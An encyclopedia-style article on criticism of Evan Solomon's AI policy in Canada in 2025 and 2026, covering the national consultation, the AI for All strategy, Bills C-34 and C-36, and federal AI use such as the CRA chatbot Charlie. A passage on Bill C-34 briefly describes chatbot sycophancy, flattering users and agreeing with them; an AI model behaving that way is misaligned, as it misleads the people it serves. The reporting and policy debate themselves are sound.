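# Criticism of Evan Solomon's AI policy in Canada, 2025 to 2026

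## Solomon's approach and the boycotted consultation, May 2025 to early 2026

Evan Solomon, the Liberal member of Parliament for Toronto Centre, became Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence in May 2025. Prime Minister Mark Carney wanted businesses and government departments to use AI widely to raise productivity, and Solomon put that aim ahead of a general law on AI. Critics of this approach include digital rights groups, unions, opposition MPs, and AI safety researchers worried about the most capable systems. They disagree on what the government should do instead, and some had taken opposite sides over the last attempt at a law.

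That attempt was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which Justin Trudeau's government put into Bill C-27 alongside new privacy rules. AIDA dealt with "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Those responsible for them would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, according to Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024). Deploying a system likely to cause serious physical, psychological or economic harm would have been illegal. The bill died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session.

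Solomon therefore inherited no AI statute. He had a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, dating from September 2023, which carries no penalties. He also had the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that the Trudeau government launched in November 2024 to study the risks of AI systems. The institute does not regulate anyone, but Solomon has relied on it a good deal in his answers. When an MP asked him in February 2026 what he would do about AI that surpasses human intelligence, he pointed to the institute and the $50 million invested in it, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

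### "Light, tight, right"

In his first speech as minister, on 10 June 2025, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Part of his reasoning, as reported in Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025), was that constraints on AI had not worked internationally because there were "lots of leakages" and the United States and China did not want to accept any. He said it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to go it alone. He did not rule out regulation, but said it would come in steps, beginning with privacy and data, and would be meant to ensure that the horse of AI innovation "doesn't kick people in the face".

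Bill C-27 was "not gone" at that point but was being re-examined. By late October Solomon had decided not to revive AIDA, though the government was considering which parts it might keep. He had by then promised "light, tight, right" rules on AI, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*. At a conference in Montréal that month, he pledged legislation on data transfers, deepfakes and children's sensitive data. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told the same conference that strong enforcement was "low-hanging fruit" and would bring Canada level with its peers.

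Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who founded the Mila institute in Montréal, also spoke there. "We don't just need regulation, we need international treaties," he said. Bengio and Solomon both thought Canada could not manage AI alone. This was one reason Solomon was wary of purely Canadian rules. But Bengio wanted Canada to regulate in line with its allies and seek treaties as well.

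### The earlier split over AIDA

Bengio had wanted AIDA passed. In February 2024, he told the House of Commons industry committee that an imperfect law was "better than no law, or postponing it", Tech Newsday reported. He asked for the bill to require developers to register systems above a set capacity, with information about their safety, as soon as it became law. He also wanted it to include national security risks and threats to society in its definition of high-impact systems, and to require developers to show that a system was safe before fully training and deploying it.

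Two months later, 24 organisations and 34 individuals asked the government to withdraw the bill. In the *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), they wrote that the government had consulted them inadequately or not at all, and that the result lacked democratic legitimacy. They wanted AIDA split from the rest of Bill C-27, put through a full consultation and reintroduced in revised form. The broad group of signatories included Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute and the Firearms Institute for Rational Education.

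Public records support the complaint about access. Andrew Clement, a signatory and professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Toronto, counted the groups the Trudeau government had consulted on the bill. He found 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*.

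Bengio and the April signatories all wanted binding regulation, with duties set by statute and enforced by a public body. Bengio would have accepted a flawed statute immediately, while the signatories preferred to wait for a better one, but AIDA died and they got neither. A critic who now asks Solomon for binding rules may not want AIDA back. Solomon's refusal to revive it in full does not in itself divide him from the April signatories, who had asked the government to withdraw the bill, consult properly, and then introduce a new one.

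### The national sprint

Solomon's consultation was about a national AI strategy, with regulation as one topic among many. On 24 September 2025 he announced an AI Strategy Task Force and promised a "refreshed" strategy that year, "almost two years ahead of schedule", according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025). Task force members had 30 days to consult their own networks and write recommendations. The public could answer an online survey or email a submission from 1 to 31 October. The government called the whole exercise a "national sprint".

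Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, organised both parts around eight themes. The counts below come from the annexes to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026).

| Theme | Task force members | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 4 |
| Adoption across industry and governments | 3 | 3 |
| Commercialization | 3 | 3 |
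| Scaling companies and attracting investment | 4 | 4 |
| Safe AI systems and public trust | 4 | 3 |
| Education and skills | 4 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

Eleven of the 28 members worked for companies or investment firms, among them the AI developer Cohere, the consultancy CGI and the Royal Bank of Canada. Seven were academics, three of them computer scientists. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, told The Canadian Press that the group was "skewed towards industry voices". She also wrote that it had no experts on labour or the environment, though one member was a senior researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE). No member came from an environmental, human rights or civil liberties organisation. Sam Ramadori of LawZero, an organisation that Bengio had launched, represented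 AI safety.

None of the original 27 members was Black. Gideon Christian, who studies racial bias in AI at the University of Calgary, wrote in Policy Options (2025) that he had asked Solomon's office whether any were and learned that it had no confirmation that any member was Black. Sixty Black academics, professionals and allies then sent a letter to Carney and Solomon on 15 October. The government added a 28th member the same day, according to National Magazine. The new member was a Black law student, and Christian called the appointment tokenism. He wrote that he had no quarrel with the student, but that the government had passed over many qualified Black experts. He did not make a submission to the consultation.

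The survey's wording drew as much criticism as the membership did. One question was, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Others assumed that Canada should adopt AI faster and asked about barriers and measures of success. No question mentioned the environment, job losses or human rights, though respondents could still argue for a law when answering a question about what "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" were needed. Alex Kohut, a pollster, criticized the survey's length and its mandatory open-ended questions, The Canadian Press reported. He thought some people had probably given up, and that those who finished were likely to be industry staff completing it during office hours. The department's figures partly support this. Of the 1,860 participants who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology, although 83% of all respondents said they were answering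 as individuals.

Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told The Canadian Press that he liked the consultation's urgency because Canada was slow to adopt new technology, but he thought industry had too much weight on the task force. Scassa pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the public got no extension, while the task force's reports did not appear until early February 2026. A one-month deadline is hardest on volunteers, small businesses and underfunded groups, who were also missing from the task force.

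### A boycott and a request for a seat

About 160 organisations and individuals refused to take part in the consultation and submitted an open letter as it closed at the end of October. Copies circulated in early November under the title *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). The signatories included 41 organisations, including both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund and the digital rights group OpenMedia. Eight of the organisations and ten of the individuals had also signed the April 2024 call to withdraw AIDA.

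The signatories made three demands of Solomon and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly:

- extend the deadline to 2 February 2026;
- reconstitute the task force so that it represented the public more fairly and could confront the harms of AI;
- rewrite the survey to remove its bias.

The signatories called the process a "facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda". They said Solomon's remark about "over-indexing" showed a troubling lack of understanding of harms that researchers and journalists had already documented. They listed ten areas of harm, with links to evidence for each, including wage discrimination by algorithm, the water use of data centres, wrongful arrests, sexual deepfakes and the suicides of teenagers after long exchanges with chatbots. The list did not include loss of human control over advanced AI, the danger that most concerns Bengio. The signatories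 did not propose a law. Their three demands were all about how the government should consult, and they acknowledged that they did not agree on every issue.

The boycott had exceptions. OpenMedia declined to answer what it called the survey's "biased questions" but sent the government recommendations drawn from a survey of its own community.

A second coalition, Canada's AI—Our Voices, Our Future, sought to take part in the process. Its *Open Letter to the Government of Canada* commended Solomon's "decisive action" in launching the task force and called for "better design", not delay. It proposed a Civil Society and Communities Council that would sit beside the task force with its own budget. Indigenous peoples, labour, disability advocates, young people and other groups would have seats, and the council would jointly sign off on safety benchmarks and the public engagement plan before the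 task force finalised its advice. Each recommendation would also need a plain-language account of its effects on marginalised communities, workers and the environment. The signatories included leaders at the Ontario Nonprofit Network and the policy institute The Dais, according to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. Future of Good asked Solomon's office for a response but had not received one by publication.

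Both coalitions thought industry dominated the task force and that the groups most exposed to harm were absent. The boycotters thought a submission would lend legitimacy to a decision already made. The second coalition believed that a formal share in the decision could still change it, but would also make the coalition share responsibility for the result. Neither coalition got what it wanted, as the deadline stood and the task force finished its work with 28 members and no companion council.

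### Sorting 11,300 submissions

More than 11,300 people and organisations took part in what ISED called the largest public consultation in its history, and the department counted over 64,600 answers to its 26 questions. It analysed them with a commercial survey tool and a "classification pipeline" that it built from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them by question, theme and sentiment. Staff checked the output at several stages and aimed for at least 90% success in assigning answers to categories. The department wrote its summary partly by paraphrasing or copying what the pipeline produced.

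ISED described the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". The 90% figure does not support that description. If it held across all the answers, as many as 6,500 could have been put in the wrong category. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* noted in April 2026 that the department had not explained how it measured success or which prompts it used. Solomon's office did not tell BetaKit how it had weighted the responses. The summary also does not include how many respondents held any given view.

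BetaKit counted keywords in the survey entries and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of them and language about harms in 34.6%. "Ethics" and related words were the most common group, while productivity came up in 21% of entries. A keyword count doesn't show which side people took, and the survey's own questions would have prompted words like "industry" and "investment". The boycott had also removed many of the best-organised critics from the sample. Still, the similar attention to harms and economic benefits is a poor match for a survey that gave safety and trust three of its 26 questions.

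The task force's reports went through the same pipeline. For *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), Michael Geist, a frequent commentator on Canadian technology law, fed all 32 reports to two commercial AI tools and compared the results with the official summary. He found the experts blunter and more divided than the department had made them sound. They all agreed that trust mattered for adoption, but some wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and handicap Canadian firms. The official summary presented trust as a settled objective. Geist's comparison also relies on AI summaries, but anyone can check it because ISED published the reports in full.

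Scassa credited the department for that openness and then made a similar complaint about its handling of the public's answers. In the body of the summary, respondents call for "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance". In the conclusion, she found a "general consensus" around certification standards, audits and literacy programmes, which amount to self-regulation unless a statute backs them. She called it "a rather convenient consensus around where the government was likely heading". The conclusion does soften the respondents' demands, but less than she suggests. ISED listed "risk-based regulation" among the key themes on its opening pages, and its conclusion mentions strict liability laws under the heading of security.

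### Solomon's reply to the letter

The department released the summary on 3 February 2026, according to The Wire Report's *Canadians concerned about AI’s impact on environment, children* (2026). That was one day after the deadline the open letter's signatories had asked for. Two days later Solomon appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, whose *Evidence* (2026) records the Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault reading him a passage from the letter.

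Thériault had begun with the AI sorting, asking how anyone could know that real people had written the answers when the survey accepted anonymous ones. Solomon did not address the anonymity. He said the department had finished the analysis in eight days, and that it would have taken eight to ten months without AI. He added that he and his staff had read the task force's reports themselves. Thériault then read out the signatories' objections to the short timeline, the leading questions and the missing human rights representatives. Solomon again defended the use of AI, saying the summaries were "not determinative" and that "real humans engaged". He said the outcome was "not precooked" because the government had not yet launched its strategy and was still meeting people. Thériault asked how many of the 160 signatories he had met. "I'm not aware of the names of these 160," Solomon replied, "because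 I don't know who you're talking about."

Solomon's answer met none of the three demands. On the deadline, he said only that other consultations would follow. On the task force, he thanked its members and mentioned round tables, including one that morning with Black Canadians who work in technology. He said nothing about the survey's wording. Most of his answer defended the AI sorting, which the signatories had not raised in their letter. His remark about the names was the weakest part, since the signatories had addressed the letter to him and listed their names at the end. He may well have met some of them without knowing they had signed.

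His better argument was that the process had been open. The task force reports and the public's answers were online, and Geist and BetaKit had the material for their criticism only because ISED had released it. Solomon's office had also told The Canadian Press in January that the survey was one channel among several, including round tables and "ongoing engagement with civil society organizations". But publishing the submissions does not show that they could still change anything. At the same hearing, Solomon said the strategy was in its "final stages" and laid out its guiding principle and three pillars.

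### The People's Consultation

The boycotters' promised alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, opened on 21 January 2026. Its organisers supplied background material and guides for groups that wanted to hold a local discussion and write up the results together. The suggested questions included how AI had affected people's lives, and participants could also raise other issues they thought important. In the launch statement, ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), several backers went beyond the open letter and called for legislation. Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, called for mandatory transparency, independent audits and stronger privacy and consumer protection. Mark Hancock, CUPE's national president, wanted laws to protect workers, the public and the environment. His union was now represented both on the task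 force and among its critics.

The project drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several dealt with lost jobs and income. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association recommended mandatory equity and human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, and transparency about the government's use of AI in immigration, policing and national security. Participants in one local discussion proposed taxing corporations that profit from AI adoption. A parents' group in Vancouver objected to public debate that treats AI as inevitable.

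The 65 submissions came from people recruited by a protest and the 11,300 from people willing to finish a long government form, so neither set can show what Canadians think, and polls are a better guide. A Leger survey in August 2025 found that 85% of respondents wanted governments to regulate AI tools for ethical and safe use. In a November poll of 1,687 people by Kohut's firm, 60% preferred a government that was sceptical of AI and guarded against harm, while 40% preferred one that supported AI for the sake of the economy. That 20-point gap is wide, though Kohut's poll was conducted online without random sampling and so has no margin of error.

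The organisers had planned to publish submissions on 2 February but accepted them until 23 March. Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer and Citizen Lab fellow, emailed the submissions to Carney, Joly and Solomon on 30 March, in a message that Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list. The open letter had 275 signatories by then. Khoo stressed that these views had not been part of the October sprint, and asked the ministers to confirm that the submissions had arrived and to consider them in any future law or policy. BetaKit reported that in April Solomon described the national strategy as "ready to go".

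## The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, the national strategy and the call for binding rules, February to December 2026

On 10 February 2026, five days after Solomon's committee appearance, an attacker shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. News reports later revealed that the attacker had had worrying conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had banned the attacker's account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*. Canada had no AI law setting out what a company must do after such a ban.

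The federal government raised the matter with OpenAI, and the company changed some of its internal practices. The government had not changed any of its own policies by 4 June, when it released its national strategy, AI for All. A company can change its practices faster than Parliament can pass a bill, but OpenAI could reverse the changes without breaking any AI law, and no AI regulator existed to check on them.

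Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, objected more broadly to this way of dealing with AI companies. In *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (The Walrus, 2026), Attard-Frost wrote that market forces and "closed-door deals with US tech titans" would decide how much protection Canadians got, and that the government would have no legal duty to publish its audits, evaluations or decisions. Geist, in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, proposed making companies liable when they fail to follow their own policies, which would give their pledges legal force but still let them write the terms. He opposed requiring companies by law to report users because he thought it would turn the companies into "surveillance arms of the state".

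The shooting also came while officials were still working on the strategy. Osman (2026) reported in *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* that Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist on the task force, thought the document took so long partly because public feeling about AI safety had shifted.

### Protection in AI for All

The first of the strategy's six pillars is protecting Canadians and democracy. Solomon argues that safety and adoption depend on each other, because people benefit from AI by using it, will use it only if they trust it, and will not trust something they think is dangerous. Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2026) says "Trust is not a brake on innovation" and calls trust the "north star" of the plan. In his foreword, Solomon promised to be "candid about the real concerns", including job security and privacy.

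The government wrote that trustworthy AI needs a "safety-first approach grounded in law". It meant laws on privacy and online safety, neither of which it had introduced yet. It promised a "fundamental right to privacy", legal tools against deepfakes, safer interactions with chatbots and protection from surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set each customer's price.

For AI systems themselves, the main commitments were:

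- a "Canada Trusted AI Certification program" to help people identify trustworthy products;
- $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would track risks and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models";
- work on transparency, including watermarks on AI-generated content;
- cooperation with frontier AI companies and other countries against cyber and national security threats.

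None of these would let the government keep an unsafe product off the market. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, pointed out in Policy Options that a voluntary label sets no requirement for companies and gives buyers no information about products without one. The institute can publish an unfavourable evaluation of a model but has no authority to stop a company from deploying it.

The government wanted to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. The protection pillar has no comparable targets, and Osman reported that the government had not said when it would update the privacy laws. Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, defended the slower pace on regulation, saying good rules take time, and praised a strategy driven by "pragmatism, not panic".

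### Objections to the strategy

Attard-Frost called the framework "mostly voluntary and opaque" in a post that BetaKit quoted. The government seemed to know it had to regulate, Attard-Frost wrote, but was nervous about scaring investment away. This would probably create uncertainty for businesses and the public, and leave provinces and individual sectors to fill the gap with their own rules. Attard-Frost thought AIDA had many flaws, but credited it with setting some clear requirements and mandating public disclosure. Attard-Frost wanted the government to consult the public properly on a new law, for example through a white paper and town halls.

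Maroussia Lévesque, who researches AI governance at Harvard Law School, objected to the choice of rights. Privacy and child safety matter, she wrote in The Walrus, but they leave other people "on the receiving end of AI systems unprotected". Someone whose job application an algorithm rejects, for instance, may have no complaint about privacy. She wanted people to be able to understand and contest decisions made with AI, and clear rules on which company in a supply chain is responsible when something goes wrong. But she welcomed the plan's efforts to attract researchers and build alliances.

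Cynthia Khoo, the lawyer who had sent ministers the People's Consultation submissions, said the phrase "human rights" does not appear in the strategy. The government did refer to privacy rights and the "rights of citizens". It also promised to update laws and standards to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias, but none of the specific actions listed under the protection pillar mentions bias. Khoo's broader complaint was that the government had never asked whether Canada should adopt AI, only how. She thought the emphasis on transparency and literacy left individuals to protect themselves against a far more powerful industry.

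Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian SHIELD Institute, a think tank, said the government was treating governance as "the after care for adoption" when it should come first and shape the market through rules on data, procurement and standards. Canada had spent six years trying and failing to modernise its privacy law. She said she knew little about aviation but trusted the plane that took her to Ottawa because it was regulated and went where it was supposed to go.

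Taylor Owen, the founding director of a centre on media, technology and democracy at McGill University, had advised on safety and public trust as a member of the task force. He told Osman that the document was really "an AI adoption strategy". He said the government could describe its plans for computing power "to the dollar" but had nothing similar on protection.

Owen had already given the government a legislative plan in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*. He argued that Canada could amend two bills that had died in Parliament, the Online Harms Act and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, and did not need a general AI law straight away. The amended Online Harms Act would cover AI platforms. A Digital Safety Commission would be able to demand data, audit algorithms and penalise companies. Providers would have to assess and reduce risks before and after releasing a system, strengthen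 protections for children and adopt crisis protocols for chatbots. Owen also proposed an ombudsperson and mandatory human review of consequential automated decisions. He accepted that these laws might fall short and that Canada might later need a separate AI statute.

Not all the critics wanted a law like AIDA. Geist agreed with Solomon that Canada did not need a European-style AI law, but he wanted an AI Transparency Act covering where companies use AI, which works they train it on, and what user information governments and police demand.

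### Trust and the polls

Both sides appealed to public opinion. The government cited surveys in which 34% of Canadians thought AI was good for society, 36% thought it harmful and half saw it as a threat to humanity. Its critics cited others:

| Poll | Finding among Canadians | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG and University of Melbourne, 2025 | 34% are willing to trust AI; 75% expect government to regulate it | Attard-Frost |
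| KPMG and University of Melbourne, 2025 | 32% think the benefits outweigh the risks | Owen |
| Telus, 2025 | 88% support stronger governance of AI | Owen |
| Leger, 2025 | 78% fear AI will spread false information during elections; 70% worry about their children using chatbots | Owen |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025 | 89% worry about their privacy | Owen |
| Canadian Digital Media Research Network, 2025 | 80% want penalties for AI-generated disinformation | Owen |
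| Ipsos, June 2026 | 67% feel nervous about AI; 26% feel excited | Attard-Frost |

The level of trust depends on the question asked. Owen cites 46% and Attard-Frost cites 34%, both from the same KPMG study. But the polls consistently show that most Canadians are uneasy and want government to act.

The polls are less useful for showing what would make people trust AI. The government blamed "low literacy and low trust" for holding back adoption and promised free training for everyone. Bednar doubted that training would change minds if the products were unreliable. Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University, objected to treating public doubt as a problem to fix, since people who understand AI well may still decide not to use it. The critics' theory is that binding rules would raise trust. Experience with aviation and food makes this plausible, but none of these polls tests it.

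Sheldon Fernandez, a former chief executive of the AI company DarwinAI, challenged the government's claim on different grounds. He said trust sometimes does slow innovation, because his company had to accept that AI systems are opaque to use them effectively. Only one of its dozen or so clients was Canadian, which he blamed on an extremely risk-averse business climate. If he is right, neither better training nor a new law alone would close the adoption gap.

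### Bill C-34 and the privacy bill

Some of the missing detail came within days, when the culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. Its predecessor, the Online Harms Act, had died in the same prorogation as AIDA. In March 2026, a month after the shooting, the government had reconvened its expert group on online safety to advise on newer problems, including AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

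The bill would place these main duties on social media services and AI chatbots:

| Duty | Social media | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Protect children | Yes | Yes |
| Act responsibly | Reduce exposure to seven categories of harmful content, label synthetic content, and let users flag content and block others | Reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful behaviour, and take emergency measures in a crisis |
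| Make certain content inaccessible | Yes, for child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | No |
| Publish a Digital Safety Plan | Yes | Yes |

Social media companies would have 24 hours to take down the material in the third row, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) by the law firm Osler. Osler expects the act to be among the first in Canada to put direct safety duties on chatbot operators.

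An independent Digital Safety Commission would inspect and audit companies, order them to comply and impose penalties. These could be 3% of a company's gross global revenue or $10 million, according to Markham Public Library's *Let's Break Down Bill C34*. A vendor's briefing, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Canada's Bill C-34 Would Impose Chatbot Duties and 5% Revenue Penalties*, puts the maximum for the most serious violations at $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

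The privacy bill, C-36, followed on 15 June. It would recognise a fundamental right to privacy, replace the existing rules for businesses and allow significant fines. One new regulator would oversee both the privacy and the digital safety acts, according to the law firm Miller Thomson.

Together, the two bills resemble Owen's plan. C-34 includes the commission and the three main duties he asked for, though the duty to remove content would not apply to chatbots. It also addresses part of Attard-Frost's objection, since chatbot companies would have legal duties and public reporting requirements instead of giving private assurances. Bednar got the privacy bill she had wanted, but only after the government had begun promoting AI adoption.

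The bill only partly addresses the problem that Tumbler Ridge exposed. It includes crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide and violence. Companies would also have to disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The public could then see when a company like OpenAI would contact the authorities, but disclosure alone would not ensure that the threshold was sensible.

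Lévesque's objection mostly stands, because neither bill is a general law on AI. Cofone explained that C-36 would make a company that uses an automated system to decide on loans tell applicants so and let them ask which data the system used. The bill would not limit what the system could decide. Cofone also saw a gap in the rules on surveillance pricing. A company can predict what a customer will pay from the behaviour of similar people, so a rule about that customer's own data may not prevent the company from charging them more.

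AI safety advocates gave C-34 a qualified welcome. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada called it a good first step, but said its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details, according to INsauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the scope of the duties "largely unknown", because the government would set much of it later through regulations.

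Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, also called the bill a first step but wanted Ottawa to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. A chatbot can be sycophantic without any single reply looking harmful. The duty to reduce "harmful behaviour" might cover sycophancy, but that too could depend on the regulations. The bill's listed duties for chatbots do not address the extinction risk that worries some safety advocates.

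### The bill in Parliament

In June, neither the Conservatives nor the NDP had taken a position on C-34, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *NDP, Conservatives still mulling stance on online harms bill*. The Conservatives said they would examine whether the bill protected both children and privacy. The NDP leader, Avi Lewis, asked whether it dealt with the root causes of online harms such as misinformation and sexual exploitation.

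By October, Conservative MPs had more specific objections, mostly about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Platforms could earn an exemption once the commission approved their safety plans, but the commission did not yet exist. Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, the commission would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance. Millions of people might have to prove their age in the meantime, including on platforms that later won an exemption. Tamara Kronis added that the supposedly temporary restrictions had no expiry date. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes both speeches from the House debates.

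Another Conservative, Rachael Thomas, had "big questions" about the scope of the commission's authority. Collins (2026) reported in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* that the Bloc Québécois joined the Conservatives in calling for transparency about the regulator. These demands concerned how the government would use its new powers over online services, not the general AI rules that Attard-Frost and Lévesque wanted.

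Miller had stressed the need for a regulator that could hold companies accountable, but in October he gave no timeline for setting one up, according to Global News' *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*. The House heritage committee began its hearings in November. OpenMedia asked MPs to make the commission more independent, write protection for rights into the safety plans and rethink the age checks, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*. The second request would partly address Khoo's complaint. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, suggested delaying the ban until the commission could review the plans. She also wanted the bill to explicitly require those plans to cover addictive design and recommendation algorithms.

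Miller told the committee on 1 December that he was open to amendments. With a Liberal majority, he could decide which ones passed. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The blog predicted that debate would centre on the age ban and the definition of online hate, for which the Conservatives want the stricter criminal-law test. The chatbot duties, the part of the bill closest to what happened in Tumbler Ridge, had become secondary.

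## AI in government, surveillance and jobs, 2025 to 2026

The digital safety and privacy bills mostly concern what companies do, but the federal government also uses AI and has become a large buyer and funder of it. Reviving AIDA would not have changed how departments use AI, because the bill exempted federal institutions. Critics of the government's AI use therefore want other things, such as better testing, limits on police use, protection for workers, or disclosure of the terms of a deal.

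The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* presents AI as a way to automate routine tasks and free staff for more complex work. Departments have used AI for decades, but early tools were narrow and only specialists used them. The government now wants every public servant to have a general assistant, CANChat. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, is paying Cohere $339,000 for a one-year licence to run its model in CANChat, according to The Logic (2026).

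In September 2026, Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada, which will combine Shared Services Canada with parts of three other departments. The November budget added $1 billion over five years for government technology projects. The government also said it was on track to cut the public service by 10% by 2029 (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*).

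### Who makes the rules

The main rule for departments is the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that rates the system's likely effects from level I to level IV. The department must also tell people about the automation, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

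The directive is an administrative policy, so the Treasury Board can change it without a vote in Parliament, and no outside regulator enforces it. It also applies only to decisions, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives someone wrong tax advice, even if that person then files an incorrect return. The public service strategy separately requires departments to disclose which AI tools they use and what for, according to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*.

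Solomon speaks for the government on AI, but other ministers and bodies control much of its use:

| Matter | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Solomon |
| Directive on automated decisions | Treasury Board |
| Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) | François-Philippe Champagne, minister of finance and national revenue |
| Federal purchasing | Joël Lightbound, procurement minister |
| Negotiating the Cohere investment | Canada Development Investment Corporation, a federal Crown corporation |

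Privacy law is also split between Bill C-36, which covers businesses, and the older Privacy Act, which governs what federal institutions do with personal information. The government promised in AI for All to keep reviewing the Privacy Act but set no date for a bill, according to DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026).

### Charlie and the Revenue Agency

Alissa Centivany and colleagues counted more than 218 AI applications that the CRA had tried or used. In April 2026, a CRA spokesperson said the agency was using 19 AI systems (Rana, 2026, *The CRA says it’s using AI*). Both figures can be right, since Centivany's count includes tools the agency only tried.

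The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) uses AI to score all individual and corporate returns for audit risk and sends the high-risk ones to human auditors, according to AI Today's *CRA discloses AI use*, a summary of a Global News report. The agency says no automated system makes final decisions on personal files, but the score influences whose returns auditors examine.

Centivany and colleagues also say that Charlie, the agency's chatbot, was wrong 67% of the time. The figure matches the result of a test in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), but the auditors asked Charlie only six questions. They also asked human agents general tax questions in 167 calls between February and May 2025.

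| Who answered | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Charlie | 2 of 6 |
| Other public AI tools | 5 of 6 |
| Human agents, individual taxes | 17% |
| Human agents, benefits | 56% |
| Human agents, business taxes | 54% |

Six questions are too few to give a precise error rate. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, four wrong answers would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 22% and 96%. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports what the agency had spent on Charlie, and the test is enough to show that the chatbot was unreliable. The test doesn't show that people would have got better answers by phone. Phone agents did much better on questions about a caller's own account, with 93% accuracy for individual taxes in a sample of recorded calls, but Charlie could not handle those questions at all.

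The Charlie that the auditors tested was also an older system that followed fixed rules and did not generate new text, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The agency moved Charlie to generative AI in November 2025 and reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The 67% figure therefore describes a version that the agency has replaced, and an independent test of the new one would be more useful to both sides.

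The government has better evidence for another tool. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) reported that AI Answers, an assistant for questions about federal services, was 95% accurate in English and 94% in French. Experts checked 800 questions from a trial. The government was evaluating its own product, but its sample was far larger than the one the auditors used for Charlie.

*Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (Policy Options, 2026) argues against automation by citing immigration errors and social-assistance breakdowns, which it presents as failures of systems without human judgement. Charlie is weak support for that argument because the human agents often failed too. Automated benefit decisions are a more serious concern, since a mistake can cost someone their income. The signatories of the 2025 open letter cited a Dutch court ruling that an automated system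 for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights.

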